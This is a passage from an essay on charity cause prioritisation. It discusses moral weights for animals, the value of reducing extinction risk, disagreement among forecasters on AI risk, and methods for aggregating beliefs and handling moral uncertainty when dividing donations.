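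Shiller replied that each party has evidence the other lacks, so they need not agree. He also pointed out that the story depends on odd priors. If a person thinks there is a limit to how intense any creature's feelings can be, then learning that her own are intense makes it less likely that the alien's are ten times as intense. This is a good reply, but it makes a hen's moral weight depend on a prior about feelings in general, which is as hard to justify as the priors about deworming.

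His defence also covers doubt about what a hen feels, but not the doubt many donors have about whether a hen's pain matters as much as an equal human pain. Shiller suggests that theories can share a unit if they value something for the same reason. For example, a theory that values only pleasure and one that values pleasure and freedom can agree about pleasure, so the donor can use pleasure to compare them. Theories that disagree about why anything matters can't be compared this way.

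The choice of unit can overturn a large advantage, as *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* illustrates. Suppose hedonism has an even chance of being true. If it is true, a grant for animals does 500 units of good and a health grant does one. If it is false, the animal grant does one unit and the health grant does 1,000. The health grant does more good on average, 500.5 units to 250.5, although the animal grant does 500 times as much good if hedonism is true. This example does not refute the case for animals, since different numbers would favour them, and the post does not present it as a refutation.

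### People who do not exist yet

Estimates of the value of preventing extinction usually multiply the reduction in its probability by the number of people who would otherwise never live. In one set of figures from the discussion of *Which cause area is best?*, each dollar lowers the probability of extinction by one in a hundred trillion, and at least 10⁴⁰ future lives are at stake. That is at least 10²⁶ expected lives per dollar, while bed nets save one life for $5,500.

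A commenter replied that this assumes humanity will survive everything else. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, removing this year's risk adds only one year to humanity's expected future. For ten billion people, that is ten billion years of life. A hundred-trillionth of that is 0.0001 years per dollar, or $10,000 for each year of healthy life, compared with about $110 for nets.

The commenter's calculation is also wrong. Removing all of this year's risk is worth one year's value, so the value of a dollar depends on the share of that risk it removes. If the risk is 0.1% a year, a dollar that lowers the probability by one in a hundred trillion removes one hundred-billionth of the risk. The cost is then $10 per year of healthy life, less than for nets.

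The philosopher David Thorstad works out the general case in *High risk, low reward*, using a model from the philosopher Toby Ord. In the model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it gains v from this century and an expected v(1 − r)/r from later ones, for a total of v/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. The expected gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or f × v, so even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one century.

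Halving a 20% risk of extinction is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, because it raises the chance of survival by more but protects a future that is shorter on average. Many people who work on extinction put the risk this century at around 20%. If the risk stays at that level, the future is worth only four centuries on average.

Thorstad's limit rules out astronomical value from reducing extinction risk, but it does not show that bed nets are better. A century of eight billion people contains 800 billion years of life. Spending $1 billion on nets adds about nine million years, so spending it on extinction risk would do as much good if it removed one part in 88,000 of this century's risk. If that risk is 20%, this means lowering it by about 0.0002 percentage points, and nobody knows whether $1 billion can do that.

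### What happens after this century

Thorstad relaxes his assumptions one at a time. Cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century if every century has the same value, half a century if value grows linearly over time, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time. If value stays constant but the risk falls by a tenth in every century, the gain is only five ninths of a century.

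The result changes much more if the danger is temporary. Ord and others believe humanity is in a "time of perils", when it has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to manage that power. If it does learn, they expect the risk to fall and stay low. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

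| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The high estimates therefore depend on the danger ending soon and the later risk being very low. Thorstad doubts both. If technology causes the risk, better technology may well increase it. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen. Greater unity, for example, would not help enough. Some countries contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as they do.

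Thorstad takes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, richer societies care less about further consumption and spend more on safety, so the risk rises and then falls. But the risk in that model comes from consumption, while most people who worry about extinction think it comes from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, though each country would rather leave the cost to others. Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under a single manager, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper.

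Thorstad's critics answer that a constant risk is a strong assumption too. One reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed out that even a risk of 0.01% per century makes surviving ten billion years all but impossible, and found such certainty absurd. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's view that giving humans either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years would be overconfident. It also argues that a constant risk could be much lower than people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought that at least ten times too high. If both are equally credible, humanity's expected survival is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. A constant risk of 0.018% a year gives the same expected survival, and is much closer to Ng's figure than Stern's.

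For the same reason, a donor can find Thorstad mostly convincing and still get a high estimate. Suppose she is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.001% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries in the first case and about 1,600 in the second, so it is worth about 16 centuries on average. Nearly all of that value comes from a scenario she considers very unlikely. Deciding whether to act on the estimate again raises the problem of small probabilities and large prizes, though a 1% chance is not tiny.

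In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán rebuilds the model for Rethink Priorities, using years instead of centuries to show how long an intervention's effects last. In one example, an action halves the risk of extinction for five years. If the risk is 0.22% a year for the first century and 0.01% a year afterwards, and the world ends after 10,000 years, the action is worth about 29 years of human life. If the risk stayed at 0.22% a year forever, it would be worth 2.5 years. The entire difference comes from years after the first century, beyond the lifetimes of people alive today.

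### Which causes lead, and when

Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, by Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck, summarises a series of reports that compare global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. The ranking of these causes changes with the donor's moral views and attitude to risk.

| What the donor assumes | What the comparison favours |
|---|---|
| Maximise expected value, count all future people, and expect the danger to pass soon | Preventing extinction, possibly by an astronomical margin |
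| Maximise expected value, but count only the next few generations | Preventing extinction and helping animals are comparable; preventing extinction is probably no more than ten times as good as global health |
| Give additional weight to the worst outcomes | Preventing extinction and helping insects both gain |
| Dislike the risk of making no difference | Helping people gains over helping shrimp, and living people over possible ones |
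| Dislike unknown probabilities | Programmes with good evidence gain |
| Accept contractualism, which asks what a donor could justify to each person affected | The most reliable health programmes beat preventing extinction, and probably most work for animals |

The first row depends on many uncertain premises, including that humanity will build advanced AI that does what people want and will use it to control other dangers. Fischer and Clatterbuck think the probability that all the premises are true is low enough that betting on them may be fanatical.

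Helping hens ranks well under more assumptions than helping shrimp or insects. Shrimp are far more numerous than hens but less likely to be able to feel anything, so a donor who dislikes the risk of achieving nothing ranks them lower. Rethink Priorities' *The risks and rewards of prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* found that helping chickens beat helping shrimp or humans whether the donor maximises expected value, gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or dislikes making no difference. Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* found that cage-free campaigns were cost-effective under nearly every reasonable kind and degree of risk aversion she tried.

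Duffy chose those degrees of risk aversion using her own intuition and an online poll. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would give up saving ten lives for certain only for a more than 5% chance of saving 1,000, although a 1% chance has the same expected value. She used that as her moderate level. Helping caged hens also did better than a programme to stun shrimp before slaughter, because slaughter is brief, while hens spend most of their lives in cages.

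However, varying the donor's attitude to risk does not show how much the result depends on the moral weight given to a hen. In the comparison with nets above, a donor who gives a hen 0.001 of a person's weight prefers nets even if she is risk-neutral. Duffy also counted only the direct effects of each programme.

Rethink Priorities brought these questions together in the model behind its Cross-Cause Fund, which includes moral weights, attitudes to risk and how much to discount the future. The organisation argues against giving everything to the top-ranked cause, because the model is imperfect and extra money does less good as a cause receives more. One reader of the announcement worried about the makeup of the team that built the model. By his count, made with the help of an AI chatbot, half of the research team had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global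 health. This does not make the numbers wrong, but a hen's moral weight depends heavily on the researchers' judgement, and two members of the team had worked on the project that produced that weight.

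## What it means when another careful calculator disagrees

A donor who has compared nets, therapy and hen campaigns and chosen nets will know of careful people who chose differently. Their disagreement may be a sign that she made a mistake. How much it should change her mind depends on whether the disagreement is about facts or values, and on whether the others reached their views independently.

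### Rational people with the same prior

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors are common knowledge between them, those posteriors must be equal. A posterior is what someone believes after taking in the evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

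Suppose Ann and Ben both start out thinking that a programme has a 50% chance of working. Each then sees some small trials, which come out positive 80% of the time if the programme works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Ann sees two positive trials, so her odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Ben sees one negative trial, so his odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20%. When they tell each other these figures, Ben can work out that Ann saw two more positive trials than negative ones, and Ann can work out that Ben saw one more negative trial than positive. Combining all the results gives them both odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. This is higher than 57%, the average of their two figures, because Ann had seen more evidence.

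If Ben had started at 20% instead of 50%, the same exchange would leave him at 50% and Ann at 80%. Each would know the other's figure and how the other reached it, and the theorem would give neither a reason to change their estimate.

Charity calculators are like Ann and the more sceptical Ben. Two people can accept the same Kenyan deworming trial and still differ more than twofold on its effect, because their priors differ. So calculators most clearly fail the condition of a shared prior. They come closer to meeting the condition of common knowledge, since several of them publish their models. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also identifies identical priors as the doubtful assumption in practical disagreements, and adds that people may struggle to make their honest estimates common knowledge. The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2015) points out in *People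 with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the proof also requires the two people to have common knowledge that they share a prior and that both update it by the rules of probability.

The theorem is still useful to a donor because some differences between priors come from evidence that nobody has managed to share. Ben may be sceptical because he has watched many promising programmes fail. If he could list those failures, Ann would take them into account, but usually he can't, because he has only a general impression built up over years. Ann therefore has some reason to move towards Ben even though she can't see what he is relying on.

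### Meeting halfway or standing firm

Philosophers who study disagreement usually begin with "peers", meaning people who have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. Adam Elga and David Christensen defend conciliatory views, on which someone who learns that a peer disagrees should move a long way towards the peer's view. In Christensen's example, two friends each work out in their heads each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been right equally often in the past, so until they check, neither should stay confident in his own figure.

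Thomas Kelly defends a more steadfast view, on which what people should believe depends heavily on what the evidence really supports. If one friend added up correctly and the other made a mistake, the one who was correct has less reason to change their answer, even though both feel equally sure.

The two views lead to different estimates of how much therapy benefits a patient's household. In 2023, the Happier Lives Institute estimated that each other household member gains 38% as much as the patient, while GiveWell estimated 15%. If each had treated the other as a peer and averaged the two figures, both would have used about 27%. For a household of six, that would have cut the institute's estimate of the total benefit by a fifth and raised GiveWell's by a third.

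On Kelly's view, both organisations should instead have gone back to the three small studies behind the figure. Until the institute corrected its misreading of one of them, GiveWell had no good reason to move towards the institute's figure, however careful the institute was in general. The institute later lowered its figure to 16%, so meeting halfway in 2023 would have made GiveWell's figure worse and the institute's much better. Neither knew in advance which figure was more accurate, so averaging would have been a reasonable hedge, but finding out why the figures differed helped more.

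Both views assume that the people involved are peers, which is hard to establish. GiveWell and the institute disagreed about seven steps in the same calculation. Elga argues that in tangled disputes like this, people seldom count each other as peers, because each already thinks the other is wrong about many related questions. This could let a calculator dismiss anyone who disagrees with her often enough. To prevent this, Christensen requires her to judge the other person's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. She could look at how often the other has found and corrected errors, or how well past predictions turned out, though most charity calculators have only a short record of this kind.

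### When the disagreement is about values

Suppose one donor values a young child's life at 116 years of doubled consumption and an equally thoughtful donor values it at 50. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to their disagreement, because it is about the probability of an event, and a moral weight isn't a probability.

Whether the two donors should move towards each other's figures depends on whether there is a moral truth they could be wrong about. Moral realists think there is a moral truth that does not depend on what anyone believes. If they are right, at least one of the donors is mistaken, and each donor's considered judgement is evidence about the truth, so the case for moving is the same as in the restaurant. Anti-realists think there is no such truth. If they are right, the figure of 50 expresses what the second donor cares about. The first donor could adopt the midpoint of 83, but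 doing so would not bring her closer to a correct answer.

An anti-realist can still learn from the disagreement. The other donor may know a fact she missed, such as how many child deaths extra income prevents, in which case part of the dispute was factual. He may show her that 116 conflicts with another judgement she holds more firmly. If people who started out with values like hers tend to move towards 50 after years of thought, that is some evidence of what she would value after more thought. None of this gives her a reason to move towards someone whose basic concerns differ from hers.

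### Marcus Davis on weak philosophical evidence

Marcus Davis, the head of Rethink Priorities, thinks that nearly everyone who ranks causes is too confident. In *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* (2025), he accepts that donors can easily defend saving 100 lives over saving 10. But choosing between nets and hen campaigns, or between nets and preventing pandemics, requires positions on ethical theory, decision rules and how much possible future people count, and he thinks the evidence for any such position is weak.

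Part of Davis's case is that philosophers rarely claim to prove an ethical theory. Instead, they show that its rivals have unwelcome implications, and they disagree about which implications are bad enough to rule a theory out. Davis's example is a table from Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which tests five views about creating new people against twelve cases. Every view has problems in at least one case. Beckstead preferred the view with the fewest problems, but acknowledged that other cases might have given another result. Davis finds it hard to see how anyone could be 90% sure of a view on evidence like this.

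Davis also asks how the debate would look to an outsider. In his example, scientists have argued for decades over ten rival theories about the origin of life, with no prospect of decisive evidence, and their careers depend on the theory they started with. He thinks an outsider should put little more than 10% on any one theory, and an expert not much more than 20%, even if many experts claim to be at least 75% sure. He adds that people who follow charity evaluators usually distrust the result of a single randomised trial, although he thinks a good trial is much stronger evidence than a good philosophical argument.

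Davis doubts rankings of charities across causes. If two charities pursue the same goal, the less efficient one is still worse on every view. He takes his doubt as a reason to spread money among causes, though he does not argue for that in detail.

An obvious objection is that Davis's own case is a philosophical argument. He answers that he objects to high confidence in such arguments, not to all use of them, and that the worry is greatest where few people have worked on a question for long. That seems right, but the comparison with biology leaves out the fact that several ethical theories can recommend the same charity. A donor who gives no theory more than a 10% chance of being right may still be 70% sure which charity to choose. She can be more confident when choosing between saving 100 lives and saving 10, where the theories agree, than when the choice involves hens, where they often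 disagree.

In his reply, Vasco Grilo, by contrast, commits fully to one theory, on which only the total balance of pleasure and pain matters, but he is still unsure which charities are best. Saving human lives changes how much land people farm, and so how many tiny worms, mites and springtails live in the soil. Grilo estimates that GiveWell's top charities affect the welfare of these animals about 88,000 times as much as they affect human welfare. He puts the chance that the animals' lives are bad on balance at 55% to 59%, so he can't tell whether saving a human life does good or harm. Few donors will accept his view, but it shows that people who agreed on every moral question would still disagree about the ranking, because they would disagree about what the animals feel.

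Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist, agreed with much of the essay but defended firm convictions. He compared ethics to choosing a career, where the answer depends on facts but also on a person's own interests and commitments. On this view, someone who has thought hard about whether creating happy people is morally important can reasonably be sure of her answer even if others reject it. Davis thought the comparison gives too much room to personal taste.

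Gloor also argues that moral uncertainty is in tension with moral realism, because someone who is unsure what the moral truth is has only a vague grasp of it, and so has little reason to be confident that it exists. Davis replied that people can be sure life on Earth had a cause without knowing what it was. Gloor answered that an observer in the right place could have watched life begin, while on some versions of realism no observer could ever check a moral claim.

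Davis noted that most English-speaking philosophers accept or lean towards realism, which he counts as some evidence against Gloor. Gloor pointed out that many of these philosophers are confident, so if confidence amid disagreement is a mistake, they are making it too, which is a reason to trust them less. The two ended up fairly close in practice. Neither thinks that anything goes, and Davis expects that anti-realists who disagree would still have to bargain or pool their views, much as uncertain realists would.

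### Whether discussion brings estimates together

If careful people disagree mainly because they have seen different evidence or misunderstood each other, a long, well-run discussion should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this on the probability of human extinction, which strongly affects estimates for charities working on catastrophic risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on the risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. They made individual forecasts, then refined them in teams over four stages. Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers paid for persuasive written arguments and for accurate predictions of what other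 participants would forecast. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert finished with a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster with 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the institute reports final medians of 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They consider this puzzling if the participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated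 how worried others were.

According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive became 38% less spread out with discussion during the tournament, while experts' estimates became 35% more spread out.

The format may explain some of the failure. Participants later complained about slow written exchanges, hurried notes from teammates and the loss of people who dropped out. The institute therefore tried something more intensive in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI, and asked them to spend eight weeks reading, arguing in writing and on video calls, and looking for the questions that divided them. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were all experts. The catastrophe in question was extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.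 The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) gives these medians:

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

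The concerned group's estimate of the risk was 250 times the sceptics' at the start of the debate and 167 times at the end. If a charity could remove a thousandth of the risk, a donor who trusted the concerned group would expect it to save 167 times as many people alive today as a donor who trusted the sceptics would. The small change was only partly a result of the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk.

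The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. They agreed that AI would probably outperform people in most economically important work by 2100. They disagreed about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust an argument with many steps. Sceptics expected change to be slow, as it usually has been. Concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

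The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The institute notes that this is unsurprising, because if one question could close a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

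Scientists who run joint studies with their critics report somewhat more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory, but several learned under what conditions each side's theory held. They could collect new data together, which forecasters of events in 2100 can't do.

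Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Participants' accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-run risk, so a donor can't use these scores to decide whose extinction estimate to trust.

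The same results give conciliatory views some support. The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, so someone who had moved to the median would probably have done better on these questions than someone who had stood firm. But most of the questions were about events a few years away, and several had a known starting point and a clear trend. Answering them is more like estimating how long a net lasts than how long humanity will survive.

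A newer survey suggests that events can bring the groups closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in the summer of 2025 and again about nine months later, after a period in which AI improved quickly. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. However, this was a different panel from the tournament's, and the scale measures how much AI will change society, not how dangerous it will be.

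### Agreement that counts only once

Few donors have time to investigate all this, so most defer to someone who has. *July '25 EA Newsletter Poll* (Tremlett, 2025) asked readers whether they could rationally choose between causes without engaging deeply with philosophy. David Mathers thought it could be rational to follow a consensus of people with more expertise. Jack Malde saw no way to do this when intelligent, altruistic people disagree, often because their values differ, and he doubted that anyone can defer on their own underlying values. Anthony DiGiovanni would defer to someone who has visibly thought hard about the question, but only if he had reason to believe the person's basic philosophical attitudes were close enough to his own.

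Deferring to others saves work, but it makes agreement harder to interpret. If five friends all tell a donor to fund bed nets, but four of them are following GiveWell, she has learned only the views of GiveWell and the fifth friend.

Evaluators who do their own calculations can share sources too. If five of them are equally accurate and half the variance of each one's error comes from something they all share, averaging all five is about as accurate as averaging 1.7 independent evaluators. Adding more evaluators like these would never make the average as accurate as that of two independent ones. In global health, many estimates start from the same trials and the same figures for deaths by cause, and Coefficient Giving takes its value for a young child's death from GiveWell.

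The groups in the tournament had social ties. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have worried about AI for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters are also a small community and have discussed forecasts with each other at length. The concerned group in the later project was recruited through referrals from the movement and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. A donor shouldn't treat the agreement of eleven such people as eleven separate judgements, and the same is true of the sceptics. Participants seemed aware of how much their peers influenced them. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their peers' views would change. The institute thinks this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest new evidence, though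 it could also be social pressure.

This gives calculators a reason to publish their own estimates before moving towards anyone else's. If GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute had met halfway in 2023 and both published 27% for household benefits, readers would have seen them agree on a figure that neither had found in the evidence.

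## Combining the numbers or dividing the money

A donor who has heard from two evaluators and still trusts both can average their estimates and fund the charity that ranks first, or she can split her money between their two recommendations. Averaging can lead her to a choice that both evaluators reject.

### Averages that overrule everyone

Suppose a grant would help to pass a new farming law. In state 1, the law makes livestock farming grow, and in state 2, the law makes it shrink. A cares mainly about farmers' incomes, so she values the grant at +10 in state 1 and −10 in state 2. B cares mainly about animals, so he values it at −10 and +10. A thinks state 1 has a 90% chance, while B thinks state 2 has a 90% chance. Each expects a value of (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) = 8 from the grant, so both want to make it.

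A donor who averages A's and B's probabilities gives each state a 50% chance. If she also averages their values, she gets 0 in both states, so she thinks the grant is worth nothing. She would then fund a safe project that A and B both value at 1 instead, although both think the grant is eight times as good.

The donor's average includes combinations that neither evaluator believes in. A's probabilities with B's values give −8, and so do B's probabilities with A's values. Averaging the probabilities and the values separately gives these two mixed cases the same weight as the evaluators' own estimates, and the four add up to zero. Including the mixed cases is reasonable if the donor thinks that A may be right about farming while B is right about what matters, but it is hard to defend if she only wants to act on behalf of A and B.

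Averaging can also make a charity look better than anyone thinks it is. Suppose one evaluator believes $1,000 of therapy produces 100 recoveries worth 1 unit each, and another believes it produces 10 recoveries worth 10 units each. Both value the therapy at 100 units and the same money spent on nets at 200. Averaging their estimates gives 55 recoveries worth 5.5 units each, or about 300 units, which puts therapy ahead of nets.

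A cleverer way of averaging does not help. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that forms its probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its values only from its members' values. They also required the group to accept any probability its members all agree on, and never to choose an option when there is another that every member prefers. They proved that the group can meet these conditions only by adopting one member's probabilities.

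Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result for groups that choose as a single person would, with one set of probabilities and one set of values. If such a group must prefer whatever all its members prefer, it has to copy one member. If it must also side with any member who has a preference when the others are indifferent, no rule works. Mongin later noted that the problem disappears if the members have the same probabilities or the same values, and that there are some exceptions when his technical assumptions are relaxed.

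The donor could average the final results instead of the inputs. A and B both expect 8, so the average is 8 and the grant goes ahead. But she would no longer have one set of values, because how much she cares about animals would depend on what the farming law turned out to do. In state 1, to which A gives 90% and B gives 10%, A's values would count nine times as much as B's, and in state 2 the reverse would be true.

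### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that the group was wrong to promise to follow every unanimous preference. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Each therefore expects at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from the duel and prefers to fight. They agree only because their beliefs contradict each other. If both thought the odds were even, each would expect −2.

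Gilboa and colleagues therefore make unanimity binding only where everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. This weaker condition removes the impossibility. The group's values and probabilities must then each be a weighted sum of its members', so the donor may average both. They conclude that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason for anyone else to approve of the duel, but leave open whether it should take place. On their view, A and B's agreement about the farming grant does not bind the donor either.

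A smaller flaw in averaging probabilities is that the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after new evidence, even though the order should not matter. Suppose one adviser is 90% sure that a programme works and another is 50% sure, and then a trial produces a result that is four times as likely if the programme works. If the donor averages first, she starts at 70% and the trial raises her to 90.3%. If the advisers update first, they reach 97.3% and 80%, which average 88.6%. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group avoids this problem if it averages values in the ordinary way but combines probabilities by multiplying them and taking a root. Here, that means taking the square root of the product of the odds, which gives 75% before the trial and 92.3% after it, whichever step comes first.

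These results help a donor who wants one answer from several advisers, but they are less useful to someone who cannot say how much weight each set of values should have or what adding them together would mean.

### One budget, two moral views

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty ask how someone should act when she is unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose a donor with $100,000 to give is 60% confident that only people matter morally and 40% confident that animals matter too. The table shows how much good $1,000 would do at each of two charities according to each view.

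| | Health charity | Hen charity |
|---|---|---|
| People-only view (60%) | 1 | 0 |
| Animal-inclusive view (40%) | 1 | 10 |

She could follow the view she finds most likely and give everything to health. But Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result of this rule depends on how she counts theories. If she split the people-only view into three versions, each with a probability of 20%, the animal-inclusive view would become the most likely and the hens would get everything, although her beliefs about animals had not changed.

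The most popular alternative is to maximise expected choice-worthiness, which means multiplying an option's value on each theory by the probability of that theory and adding the results. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends this approach at book length. For this donor, the health charity scores (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 1) = 1 and the hen charity scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she gives everything to the hen charity. She would do the same if she were only 11% confident in the animal-inclusive view. Critics call this fanaticism, because a theory she thinks is probably false can determine where her money goes if the stakes are high enough on that theory.

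The method also needs a common unit, as weighing hens against people did. The two views agree about people's health, which is one reason to use health as the unit. But the donor could instead score the best charity on each view as 1. The animal-inclusive view would then give the hen charity 1 and the health charity 0.1, the totals would be 0.64 for health and 0.4 for hens, and she would give everything to health. With health as the unit, the hen charity has the higher total unless a unit on the animal-inclusive view is worth less than a sixth of a unit on the people-only view.

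### Parliaments and bargains

Newberry and Ord work out rules for an imaginary parliament like the one that Tomasik recommends to donors who are unsure about hens. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the donor's confidence in it, so this donor's parliament has 60 delegates for the people-only view and 40 for the animal-inclusive view. The delegates negotiate and then vote. While negotiating, they believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Under a lottery, even a small minority could affect the result, so the majority has a reason to compromise. The option with the most votes actually wins, but because the delegates are imaginary, the donor can assume that they don't know this.

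The donor doesn't have to put the theories' values on a common scale, because each theory's power depends only on the donor's confidence in it. That also protects the donor from fanaticism. But the parliament does not always lead to a compromise. If the good each charity does is proportional to the money it gets, a 60–40 split is worth as much to each side as a lottery for the whole sum in which health has a 60% chance of winning. Neither side has a reason to vote for the split, and the health charity, with 60 votes, gets all $100,000.

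Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula that the mathematician John Nash developed for negotiations. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The bargain is the option that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks, with each gain raised to the power of the donor's confidence in that side:

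(people-only gain)^0.6 × (animal-inclusive gain)^0.4

Suppose each side's fallback is the result it likes least, in which the other side's favourite charity gets all the money. If a share *h* of the money goes to health, the people-only side gains in proportion to *h* and the animal-inclusive side in proportion to 1 − *h*. The product is highest when *h* is 0.6. If the fallback is instead that the donor gives nothing, *h* rises to two thirds, because the animal-inclusive side now counts the good the health charity does as a gain.

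| Method | Health charity | Hen charity |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choice-worthiness, with people's health as the common unit | $0 | $100,000 |
| Expected choice-worthiness, with each view's best charity counting as 1 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Parliament | $100,000 | $0 |
| Bargaining, falling back on the worst result | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Bargaining, falling back on no gift | $66,700 | $33,300 |

Bargaining seems to match what many people do when they are torn between causes, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that it does so for the right reason. The formula ranks a split equal to a weighted coin toss that gives health the whole $100,000 60% of the time, yet few people who want to split their gift would accept the toss. Since nobody actually negotiates, nothing determines what the fallback should be either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least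 one version of maximising expected choice-worthiness, though they think the best argument for bargaining is its partial resistance to fanaticism.

Maximising expected choice-worthiness also leads to a split if returns diminish. Suppose the good each charity does rises with the square root of the money it gets. The donor would then give about $6,000 to health and $94,000 to hens with people's health as the common unit, or about $72,000 to health and $28,000 to hens if each view's best charity counts as 1. She still has to choose a scale, but the choice now affects only how much each charity gets.

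Some researchers treat the donor's money as if it belonged to the theories, rather than using a formula. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes imaginary agents for each theory, who receive resources in proportion to the donor's confidence in that theory and can then make deals with one another. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, also published by the Happier Lives Institute, discusses a donor who is uncertain only about where to give, and the natural proposal that if she has 60% confidence in global health, she should give it 60% of the money.

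### Karnofsky's case for dividing the money

The largest funder to face this problem chose to divide its money. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)* explains why Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, put large sums into several causes without deciding which was best. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving.

Karnofsky began with the case against dividing the money. By the estimates of the time, campaigns for hens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a person's, and no good if hens do not matter. It would be a strange coincidence if the right weight made the two about equal, so one of them is probably far better. A funder willing to risk achieving nothing should then back its best guess. Karnofsky accepted that philanthropists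 have less to fear from failure than investors, because they cannot go bankrupt in the same way.

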